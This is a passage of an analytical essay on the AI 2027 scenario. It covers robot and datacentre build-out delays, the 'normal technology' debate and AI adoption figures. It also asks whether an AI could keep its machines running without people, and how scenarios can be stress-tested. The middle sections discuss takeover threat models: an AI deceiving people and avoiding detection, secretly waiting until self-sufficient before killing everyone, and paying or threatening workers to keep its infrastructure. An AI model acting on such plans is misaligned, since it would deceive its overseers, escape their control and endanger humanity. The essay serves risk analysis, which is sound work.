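The wartime comparisons alone suggested 10 to 30 million humanoids. Looking at the parts lowered the estimate, because companies would spend most of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full production. If the scenario's robots were all humanoids, its 12 million a year would be at the optimistic end of what Epoch AI expects, and Epoch AI expects that output two years later than the scenario does.

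Drones would face much less delay, because people can build them without a special factory. The war in Ukraine raised production of small piloted drones from workshop scale to more than two million a year. An AI might therefore get drones to use as weapons years before it had machines able to replace human workers.

### Better managers, and robots that build robots

Epoch AI assumes that ordinary people run the expansion with little help from robots. *AI 2027* assumes the opposite on both points, so the two can't be compared directly.

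Superintelligent managers could greatly improve on Western building times. Human managers were in charge both in Shanghai and in the countries where a factory takes two years, so much of the extra time must come from permits, contractors and distant suppliers. Just matching Shanghai would save over a year. Going five times faster than Shanghai would mean opening a factory in about seven weeks, including installing and testing the machines. *AI 2027*'s evidence for such speeds is a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a datacentre in about a tenth of the usual time. The team takes this "with a massive grain of salt".

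Better design may matter more than faster building. Halving the number of scarce gearboxes in each humanoid would raise the limit from 500,000 to a million without any new gearbox factories. Epoch AI notes that robot software has often made up for crude hardware, for instance by letting simple grippers do precise work. A superintelligence might design a robot that needs none of the scarce parts, though it would still have to test the design.

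Epoch AI expects robots that build robots to speed up production only after the first few waves, too late to support a 2028 date. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. America could find that many workers, so replacing them with robots would not remove the main shortage. Robots would help more if they could also make gearboxes and machine tools, but only once there were a great many robots.

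Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a similar sequence. AI first directs human workers, then robot factories run without them, and eventually microscopic machines do the building. Forethought, a research organisation whose analysis the *AI 2027* team largely endorses, expects industrial growth to take off after AI research does and to be slower at first, but thinks the amount of physical labour might later double within days. If that is right, late parts and slow permits matter most in the first stage, while people still do the physical work.

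### Datacentres

Robot factories on this scale are hypothetical, but companies are already building enormous datacentres, and many are late. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that a datacentre takes two to three years to build, while a new power line in a rich country takes four to eight. It warned that about a fifth of planned datacentres could be delayed as a result. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that two new datacentres in Santa Clara, California, might stand empty for years because the city's electricity company couldn't supply them.

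Equipment is also scarce. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in August 2025 that American demand for large power transformers would exceed supply by 30% that year. Buyers were waiting 128 weeks on average. A transformer ordered that month would arrive in early 2028, after the people in *AI 2027* have lost their last good chance to keep control. Delivery delays for equipment ordered now can therefore do little to prevent the scenario's intelligence explosion, which would run mostly on datacentres that companies had started building earlier.

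Weather also delays construction. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that rain and wind had stopped builders from pouring concrete for about 60 days at a datacentre in Denton, Texas, intended for OpenAI. CoreWeave, which is renting the site, had cut its revenue forecast for the year by about 3% because a developer was late.

Neighbours can stop a datacentre project. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to datacentres in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion in the following three months. But blocked projects sometimes come back. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to annex the site of a large datacentre, and the developer carried on with plans to build it outside the city limits.

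Forecasters expected more datacentre delays in 2026. In *AI in 2026*, an essay for the venture capital firm Sequoia, Cahn predicted a "Year of Delays" for datacentres, but he also expected more people to use AI. Sightline Climate, a market research company, expected 30–50% of the large datacentres due that year to be late. These predictions were made before or early in the year, so they don't show how many projects were late.

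Some projects have gone much faster. In 2024 Musk's company xAI got 100,000 AI chips running in Memphis in 122 days, by its own count. It used an empty appliance factory instead of putting up a building, and it brought in gas turbines because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time. Environmental lawyers complained that it was running the turbines without permits. The county approved 15 of them in July 2025, about a year after the datacentre started work. In Abilene, Texas, builders broke ground on a much larger site in June 2024, and OpenAI was using the first part of it 15 months later.

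A determined company can get past delays, as xAI did in Memphis, by paying more, reusing what is already there and starting before the paperwork is finished. An AI company in a race would probably do the same, with or without a superintelligence to advise it. But xAI still needed turbines that someone had already made, and manufacturers can't supply every company that wants to copy it.

Late datacentres are also compatible with the AI Futures Project's finding that growth in computing power was mostly on schedule in 2025, because a company can start more sites than it needs. If it needs five and starts ten, each with an independent 70% chance of opening on time, it has a 95% chance of getting at least five on time. If it starts only five, the chance is 17%. Spare sites help much less when all ten are waiting for transformers from the same manufacturers.

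### Is AI a normal technology?

Even a finished datacentre changes little until people use what runs in it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in the same month as *AI 2027*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually.

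"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a new AI method from three later stages: turning it into a product, a person's or company's decision to use it, and its spread through society. A laboratory may make a breakthrough overnight, but the later stages depend on customers, employees and regulators, so a faster laboratory doesn't speed them up much.

Safety is one reason for the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of software that predicts individual people's behavior or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. When hospitals tried a more complicated tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, it missed two-thirds of cases. It had looked accurate in testing partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions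 drew on the doctors' own diagnoses.

Organisations also need time to change how they work. Electric generators did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only when they rearranged the whole building around production lines, which also meant retraining workers and giving them more independence. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

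Real-world experiments are hard to speed up. An AI can learn chess in hours by playing millions of games against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades, because a car that learns from its mistakes on a public road may kill someone. Companies also leave much of what they know unwritten, and they may not want to share the rest with an AI firm.

The two essayists say all this holds however fast AI itself improves. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they were puzzled that readers had become more receptive to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. A disappointing model isn't evidence that good ones would spread slowly. For the same reason, the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't by itself refute their view.

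### Who has to adopt it

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues reply that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but in one survey 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, which required no contract or training course. People can start using a general-purpose chatbot without rebuilding anything because it fits into a job much as an assistant would, and they sometimes do so against their employer's rules.

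This is a good answer to the story about electric factories, but the survey figure is less impressive than it looks. A doctor who once asked a chatbot to check a treatment plan counts as having used AI for a clinical decision, even if the hospital works exactly as it did before.

In the more important part of its reply, AI Futures Project names the three groups that matter in the scenario: AI companies, government (especially politicians and their staff) and the armed forces. If these groups adopt AI quickly, it makes little difference to the plot that insurers and law firms don't. AI companies face few rules about using their own models and know better than anyone how to do it. In the summer of 2025 the American defence department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year before the equivalent step in *AI 2027*. But signing a contract only begins adoption,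 and even in the scenario the military integrates AI slowly.

The team admits that industry is harder, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories, but it rejects the idea that learning from the real world must be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently wouldn't need 20 years of road tests. Nobody knows when AI will learn that efficiently, but Narayanan and Kapoor's history of self-driving cars can't rule it out.

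By November 2025, the two sides had found that they disagreed less about the next few years than readers supposed. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agreed that AI would spread gradually until someone built "strong AGI", a system that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the results would not be normal if companies built and deployed such a system within a decade. But they didn't think anyone could create it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the outside world.

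All of them also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI's results in mathematics already make that forecast look too cautious, but they required no laboratory or patients, so they barely test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the outside world limits progress. METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they have acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

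### How quickly people are using it

Generative AI has spread quickly in the United States but still takes up a small share of working hours. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports that 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 used it in August 2026, and that it spread through workplaces about three times as fast as personal computers had. Workers used it for 5.3% of their hours, up from the range of 0.5–3.5% that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for August 2024. That is about two hours in a 40-hour week, and it saved them roughly 50 minutes.

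Workplace use of AI doesn't grow steadily either. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the same tracker's figures for earlier months. The share of workers using AI at work rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026, but by August it had fallen to 40.5%. Summer holidays or chance differences between samples might explain the fall. Estimates also vary with the question asked. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that a study involving Gallup found 28% of employees used AI at least once a week.

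Heavy use seems to be growing much faster. The share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*. These figures cover both personal and work use, so they can be right even if workplace use stalled over the summer.

Hours of use may be a poor measure of influence. The AI Futures Project points out that people spend only minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. Workforce averages are useful for predicting economic growth, but much less so for predicting whether a handful of officials will come to depend on an AI's advice.

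### Prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, even though medicine is where one would most expect safety rules to slow AI down. Supervision loosens as the trial goes on, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

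Utah thus measures the delay in patients instead of months. If the service treats 20 people a day, it will get through both stages in 25 days. At five a week, it will need nearly two years. A popular AI could therefore pass quickly through a system that looks slow. Also, 500 patients may be too few to reveal a rare but serious side effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the AI may choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines, but renewing a prescription is easier than making a diagnosis, and other states would have to decide for themselves. The AI Futures Project could reply that one willing state is enough to start. Both would be right. The trial shows that a regulator can move fast on a low-risk treatment, but we can infer little from it about how the regulator would handle chemotherapy.

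### Software flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Computer security is a better test of whether people can use AI to defend themselves. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026).

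Finding a software flaw doesn't make anyone safer until someone fixes it. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about one in 23. The true share may be higher, because such a list can lag behind the repairs. Many of the flaws are probably minor.

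An AI can search a thousand programs at once, but a maintainer, who may be an unpaid volunteer, has to confirm that each flaw is real, fix it and make sure the fix doesn't break something else. AI can help with this too. Microsoft, which has far more money and staff than most maintainers, fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than it had in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026).

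The discoveries of 2026 support Vitalik Buterin's view that powerful AI can strengthen computer security, but routine maintenance has slowed defenders. Attackers face delays too, because they must turn a flaw into a working attack, and VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws they exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, though, twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited. A repair protects only the computers whose owners install it, and attackers can study it to learn how to break into the rest.

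## Whether AI could keep its machines running without people

Computers need physical repairs as well as software fixes, and people still do almost all of the physical repairs. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat humans kindly because their existence depended on ours. Some critics of AI catastrophe stories now similarly argue that an AI that killed everyone would soon have no electricity.

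### An AI with nobody to repair it

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". The research group AI Impacts replies in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* that both sides can lose a conflict. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world completely.)

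If everyone died today, the power stations would soon stop, because people run them, replace the parts that break, and make the new parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step depends on a few companies in several countries, and their engineers know a lot that they have never written down.

Without people, the electricity grid would probably fail within weeks, cutting power to datacentres long before most of their chips wore out. In a datacentre with 100,000 chips that each last six years and whose ages are evenly spread, about 46 would fail every day. Without replacements, half would still be working after three years.

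### One broken chip

Replacing a single failed chip takes a long line of people:

1. A datacentre technician finds the faulty server, takes out the board that holds the chip and puts in a spare.
2. Warehouse workers, drivers, pilots and customs officers get another spare to the datacentre.
3. Assembly workers at an electronics factory mount the chip on its board and test it.
4. Technicians at a packaging plant join the processor to its memory, which probably comes from South Korea.
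5. In a chip factory, probably in Taiwan, process engineers adjust the machines and equipment technicians repair them day and night.
6. Engineers from the Dutch company ASML service the lithography machines that print the circuits. No other company makes the most advanced kind.
7. Furnace operators grow purified silicon into large crystals, and other workers slice the crystals into wafers.
8. Miners dig up quartz. Ordinary quartz supplies the silicon, and very pure quartz, much of it from one small town in North Carolina, goes into the crucibles that hold the molten silicon.

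Every step also needs power station operators and line workers who repair cables after storms. Making chips requires existing chips, because the mine's trucks and the chip factory's machines contain them.

Automating seven of the eight steps would save a lot of wages, but the AI would still need people for the eighth. With a year's stockpile of spare parts, a datacentre could keep running for a year after a mine closed, but the stockpile wouldn't help if a power line broke.

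### RAND's search for a route to extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, makes a similar point by a different approach. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

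They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out what an AI would have to do to kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. A collapse of civilisation with survivors didn't count. They asked whether an AI could succeed and left aside whether it would try.

They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
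- control over the physical systems that create the danger
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers", in the report's words, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes

The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Maintenance is on the list because some people would survive the first disaster, especially in isolated places, and the AI would have to keep running long enough to reach them. By then, the people who kept its power on might be dead or in hiding.

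AI Impacts argues that a sensible AI wouldn't want to kill the people it depends on. RAND's version of the argument applies even to an AI that doesn't care what happens to it afterwards, because its machines might stop before it had finished killing people. RAND's study is less reassuring in general, because it covers only three dangers and a more intelligent AI might think of a fourth.

### Ten years or fifty?

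Both arguments no longer hold once AI can do without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls such AI self-sufficient. In a January 2026 post, she defines it as a population of AIs, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Intelligence alone wouldn't be enough. If people still maintained the power stations by hand, the AIs might know how to do the job but lack the robots to do it.

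In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to keep its machines running without people within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is about 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

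Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't much use, but they disagree about why. Cotra suspects that the robots' software limits them more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, particularly the hands. Picking up something fragile without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. But Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

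He worries at least as much about repair. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. For self-sufficient AI, the problem goes beyond cost, because robots would have to do the repairs. If a robot works for W hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes R hours of robot labour, including making the parts, then repairs take R/W of the robots' time. With 100 hours between breakdowns and 20 hours per repair, the robots have 80% of their time left for other work. If each repair takes 120 hours, they can't keep themselves running, and building more of them doesn't help.

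The debate also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people have but haven't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

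Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still at work, because automating chip production would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently capable AI could learn as a new employee does, by reading the manuals, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error. Lee doubts that the profits would be so large, since chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already. Clara Collier, who moderated, asked about the thousands of less glamorous components further up the supply chain, whose production nobody has much reason to automate one by one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle that work.

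Her answers work better for the Taiwanese factory than for a mine in Chile, where no AI company is recording how a mechanic fixes the pumps. But Lee's thought experiment is harder than the real problem, because the experts are still here and an AI could spend years learning from them.

The underlying disagreement is about what happens after AI research is automated. Cotra points out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all the humans from any major industry today would stop its output entirely. She calls the point when this is no longer true "adequacy", and expects AI research to reach it soon. The much better AIs that follow would learn physical skills from far less data than today's AIs need, so self-sufficiency would then depend mainly on making enough robots and deploying AI widely enough.

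Lee thinks the slow part would be getting from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to the hundred million or more affordable, repairable robots that could replace people. He expects that to take 10 to 20 years. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. They needed no great breakthrough, and the company behind them grew, but they still aren't everywhere.

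METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic supports the first half of Cotra's forecast but is barely relevant to the second half, where the shortage of robot gearboxes supports Lee's view. However, Lee's examples come from robots developed by people. Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI might skip humanoids and design tiny machines that copy themselves, more like bacteria than factory equipment. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find a way like this, but thinks developing it could take decades.

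### What would change their minds

Lee and Cotra would both watch the development of humanoid robots. Lee would move his predicted dates earlier if the robots quickly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair, even if they weren't very good. Cotra would like to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. If general-purpose robots got no better at coping with the unexpected over the next few years, she would expect self-sufficiency by this route to take longer.

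Some evidence could make both Cotra and Lee more confident in their opposing views. Suppose factories install many more specialised robots, bolted to the floor, and hire a person to bring them parts and repair them. Cotra would count this as automation spreading through the chain. Lee would take it as a sign that people remain essential, because the last 1% of a job may be the hardest to automate.

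Cotra's best suggestion is to map the whole supply chain and count how many people could vanish without affecting the AIs. She guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, and she would track how that number falls. Nobody seems to have made such a map, so forecasts of when AIs could manage without people, whether in ten years or fifty, rest largely on intuition about robots.

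### An AI could wait

One objection to AI Impacts is that a patient AI would wait until it had its own robots and factories before killing anyone, which is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*. AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI practising the skills needed to run them, because running a chip factory is much harder to hide than a lie about its goals.

That works against a secret plan but not against *AI 2027*, in which governments want the robot factories and workers help build them. Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can to produce more for less, so preparations for a world without people could look like ordinary business. An AI that is already in power may not need to hide much. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ruling AIs build a robot economy privately, and the remaining humans don't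 notice because they no longer have the power to investigate.

Waiting carries risks for the AI. *One does not simply replace the humans*, an online essay, argues that gaining control of everything from silicon mining to final assembly would take so long that other AIs could appear, some of them on humanity's side. A reader replied that people might have no power during that time, in which case the delay would not make them safe.

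As robots spread, people may also come to depend on them. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that if robots take over much of the repair work, trained people could be in short supply when something breaks. It recommends that designers favour specialised robots over general-purpose ones. If Lee is right about specialised robots, this would also keep human mechanics in practice.

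### An AI could keep its workers

An AI may not need many robots if people go on doing the work. AI Impacts argues that the AI would then have to enslave or perfectly persuade a large number of skilled people worldwide, but the AI could also pay them. A technician who replaces servers for a salary doesn't ask who ultimately benefits, and most people in the eight-step chain have never met anyone from an AI company.

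Lee thinks an AI could one day run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes nobody would put up with it. Lee and Cotra disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee expects far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are spread across the world. If robots could do all but 1% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would still have to be there to do the rest.

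The number of people an AI needs to keep its machines running matters for security. An AI that needs tens of millions has to keep a functioning economy going, while one that needs a thousand might manage with volunteers or people it can threaten.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether AIs would treat the people they need well, as Butler hoped. The AIs in the model don't plan. Those that reproduce best become more common, and from time to time a shared failure knocks out many at once, after which people can restore them. If people restore helpful AIs first, helpfulness can spread because it works like insurance against these failures. If people restore every AI alike, helpfulness dies out because it puts an AI at a disadvantage and brings no benefit in return.

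In the model, AIs that rely entirely on people for repairs can't drive the human population to zero. As people die, fewer repairs get done, so the number of AIs falls and they do less harm. This protection may disappear if AIs can repair themselves. Humans came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulations that had the same starting point and allowed some self-repair.

The 52% depends on invented settings, so it isn't a forecast. Keeping the population above zero is also a low standard, because the model treats population as a continuous quantity that could fall very far before it recovered. Since the model's AIs never plan, it can't represent an AI that behaves well only while it needs people to maintain its machines.

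### An AI could start again from very little

An AI might need only a small part of today's industry, whereas AI Impacts pictures it trying to keep that industry going. In a hypothetical case, one chip wired to a solar panel runs an AI as able as a brilliant scientist, and the AI controls two robots remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from abandoned buildings and eventually build a third robot out of scrap, none of which depends on the grid.

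Spare chips might last for decades. Romeo Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* puts the world's total at the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. Suppose an AI ran on a million of them and could salvage 10 million more in working order. If each chip lasted six years in use and unused ones didn't decay, it would have replacements for 60 years. That may be long enough to relearn how to make chips, even if Lee's pessimistic view of tacit knowledge is right.

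Robots are the weak point because their joints would wear out long before the chips did. If both robots broke down at the same time, the AI could no longer do any physical work. A larger base would be safer, but it would need more of the industry that the AI had destroyed.

An AI might survive this way, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. An AI that expected to get robots anyway would have little reason to take that risk, while one that expected people to shut it down next week would have much less to lose.

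### An AI could make a mistake

The discussion so far assumes that the AI understands its own position. But today's AIs are very good at some tasks and strangely bad at others, so one might be able to cause a disaster without being able to foresee the consequences. A reader of the AI Impacts essay describes an AI that forgets about repairs, as scenario writers do. It seizes computers, communications and power, with terrible results for humanity. Later it needs maintenance and tries to contact the right people, but the phones don't work and nobody is there to answer them.

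AI Impacts accepts that an AI might destroy itself along with us, as some people commit murder-suicide. Its argument applies to AIs with long-term goals, which need to survive to pursue them. It adds that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. The absence of long-term goals lowers the risk of a deliberate attack more than the risk of a disastrous mistake.

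RAND's version of the argument is still useful here, because a foolish AI would lose its electricity just as any other AI would. Its machines might stop while many people were still alive, but those people would have no power either.

### Control without robots

An AI could rule people while still depending on them to keep its machines running. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. That definition could be met while people still repaired the power stations. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI would need machines that run without people if it wanted a world without humans, but could dominate humans without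 such machines.

The dependence argument therefore mainly affects whether and when an AI could kill everyone. If an AI took control in 2028 and Lee's median were right, the AI would need human workers until the 2070s. That delay would make a large difference to most people alive today, and it would give humanity decades to try to regain control.

A long wait for robots may change the eventual risk of extinction less. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of extinction at about 25% if misaligned AIs take over. About 15 of those 25 percentage points come from AIs expanding their industry with too little concern for the people in the way, which they could do only after they had largely stopped needing people. The estimate, which is a guess, counts any extinction within 300 years, so a 50-year wait for robots would fit well within that period.

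Control can also require far less violence than extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, makes this its main objection to RAND's study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people in a country of 9 million. (The German army was already deep inside the country, so the bombing wasn't the only reason.)

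The Dutch railway strike shows how much power the workers had. Dutch railwaymen kept the trains running under the German occupation for more than four years. In September 1944, about 30,000 of them went on strike at the request of their government in exile. The Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed and temporarily blocked food shipments to the western cities, where a famine followed that winter. The occupation lasted nearly eight more months, until the German forces surrendered to the Allies.

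## How to test a scenario before acting on it

It may take decades to find out whether Lee or Cotra was right about robots. A government that has to decide next year whether to hire factory inspectors needs to answer the narrower question of which mistakes in a scenario would change its decision. Engineers, armies and water companies have the same problem with their own plans, and they have developed several kinds of stress test. A stress test is a structured attempt to find the assumptions that, if wrong, would change a conclusion or the decision based on it.

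### How long did it take other people?

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school course on judgment and decision-making. He asked everyone to estimate how long the rest of the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked the team's expert on curricula how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

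Kahneman and Dan Lovallo tell this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). In their terms, people take the inside view when they estimate from the details of their own plan, and the outside view when they start from the record of similar cases. The expert had known the record but hadn't used it for his own estimate until somebody asked.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out how far each one missed its original estimate, and uses those errors to correct the new estimate, without having to guess what will go wrong. In 2004 Britain's transport department adopted his figures for railways. Half of past rail projects had gone over budget by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget on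 a £100 million line therefore needs to budget £157 million.

Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) draws on records of more than 16,000 projects. Of these, 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The average cost overrun was 1% for solar power, 8% for power lines, 62% for buildings, 73% for computer systems and 120% for nuclear power stations. A datacentre with its own reactor belongs to several of these classes, so two honest forecasters could choose different classes and get very different estimates of its overrun.

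Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) used data from completed projects to compare reference class forecasting with simulation and other standard techniques, and it gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and time. But those were ordinary projects with many similar ones to compare them to, so the result is weaker support for using the method on a factory run by a superintelligence.

### Imagine that it has already gone wrong

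The psychologist Gary Klein described a quicker test, the premortem, in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project starts, the leader asks the team to imagine that it has failed disastrously. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has them all. People who would hesitate to criticise the boss's plan can do it here, because the leader has asked them to explain a failure rather than predict one.

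Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but the 1989 experiment he cites, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, doesn't support that. People gave longer explanations, with more specific events in them, when told the outcome was certain. Setting the outcome in the past or the future made little difference, and the researchers didn't measure whether the explanations were correct.

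A 2010 study by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins is better evidence. They asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence helps if people were overconfident, but the researchers couldn't tell from the study whether they were.

It makes sense to run the exercise in both directions for an AI scenario. One group could imagine that it is 2032 and the factories in *AI 2027* never reached a million robots a month. Another could imagine that they reached it on time, despite late parts and lawsuits, and explain how. If only the first group meets, the organisers will get a long list of delays but no ways around them.

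### Which assumptions does the plan rest on?

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Planners go through a plan and write down what it takes for granted, including things nobody thought to mention. They then look for assumptions that are both load-bearing, so that the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, so that something plausible could make them fail. For each of these they choose:

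- signposts, which are events that would show the assumption starting to fail
- shaping actions, which make it less likely to fail
- hedging actions, which prepare for its failure

A plan might assume that no government will lift the permit rules for robot factories. A bill to create a special economic zone would then be a signpost. Lobbying for a law that keeps safety inspections in any such zone would be a shaping action, and training inspectors in case a zone is created anyway would be a hedge.

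The method works with pencil and paper, but it tends to test assumptions one at a time. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, cites a paper by Kilian and colleagues that lists 14 uncertain factors, such as which country leads and how fast the technology spreads. The possible values of these factors combine into 15,116,544 different futures.

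In robust decision making, another RAND method, analysts use a computer to model how each of a few options would do in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which an option does badly, then try to improve the option, without first asking which future is most likely.

RAND tried this with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan worked in most of the futures, but it became very expensive when the climate got drier, less water arrived from other regions, and less rain soaked into the ground at the same time. An analyst who tested one change at a time could easily have missed this. The analysis suggested that the agency should start using water more efficiently straight away and add other measures if supplies fell.

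One way to compare options is by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available in the same future:

regret = cost of the chosen option − cost of the best option in that future

A cautious planner picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Planners have used robust decision making on the Colorado River and elsewhere. The evidence for it is mostly cases like these, and as with Shell's experience with scenarios, there is no comparison with a plan made some other way.

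### Which news would change the forecast?

People who disagree about AI can argue for years without agreeing on anything they could check. *Conditional Trees* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tries to solve this problem. A conditional tree links a distant outcome to questions that will be answered sooner. For each question, a forecaster estimates the probability of a "yes", and the probability of the outcome after a "yes" and after a "no".

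Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of takeover by 2040. She thinks there is a 10% chance that factories will make a million humanoid robots in 2028. If they do, she will raise her estimate to 38%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 18%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.1 × 38% + 0.9 × 18% = 20%. On average, her estimate will change by 3.6 percentage points (0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2) once she learns the answer. Learning next month's test scores might barely change her estimate, even if many people bet on them.

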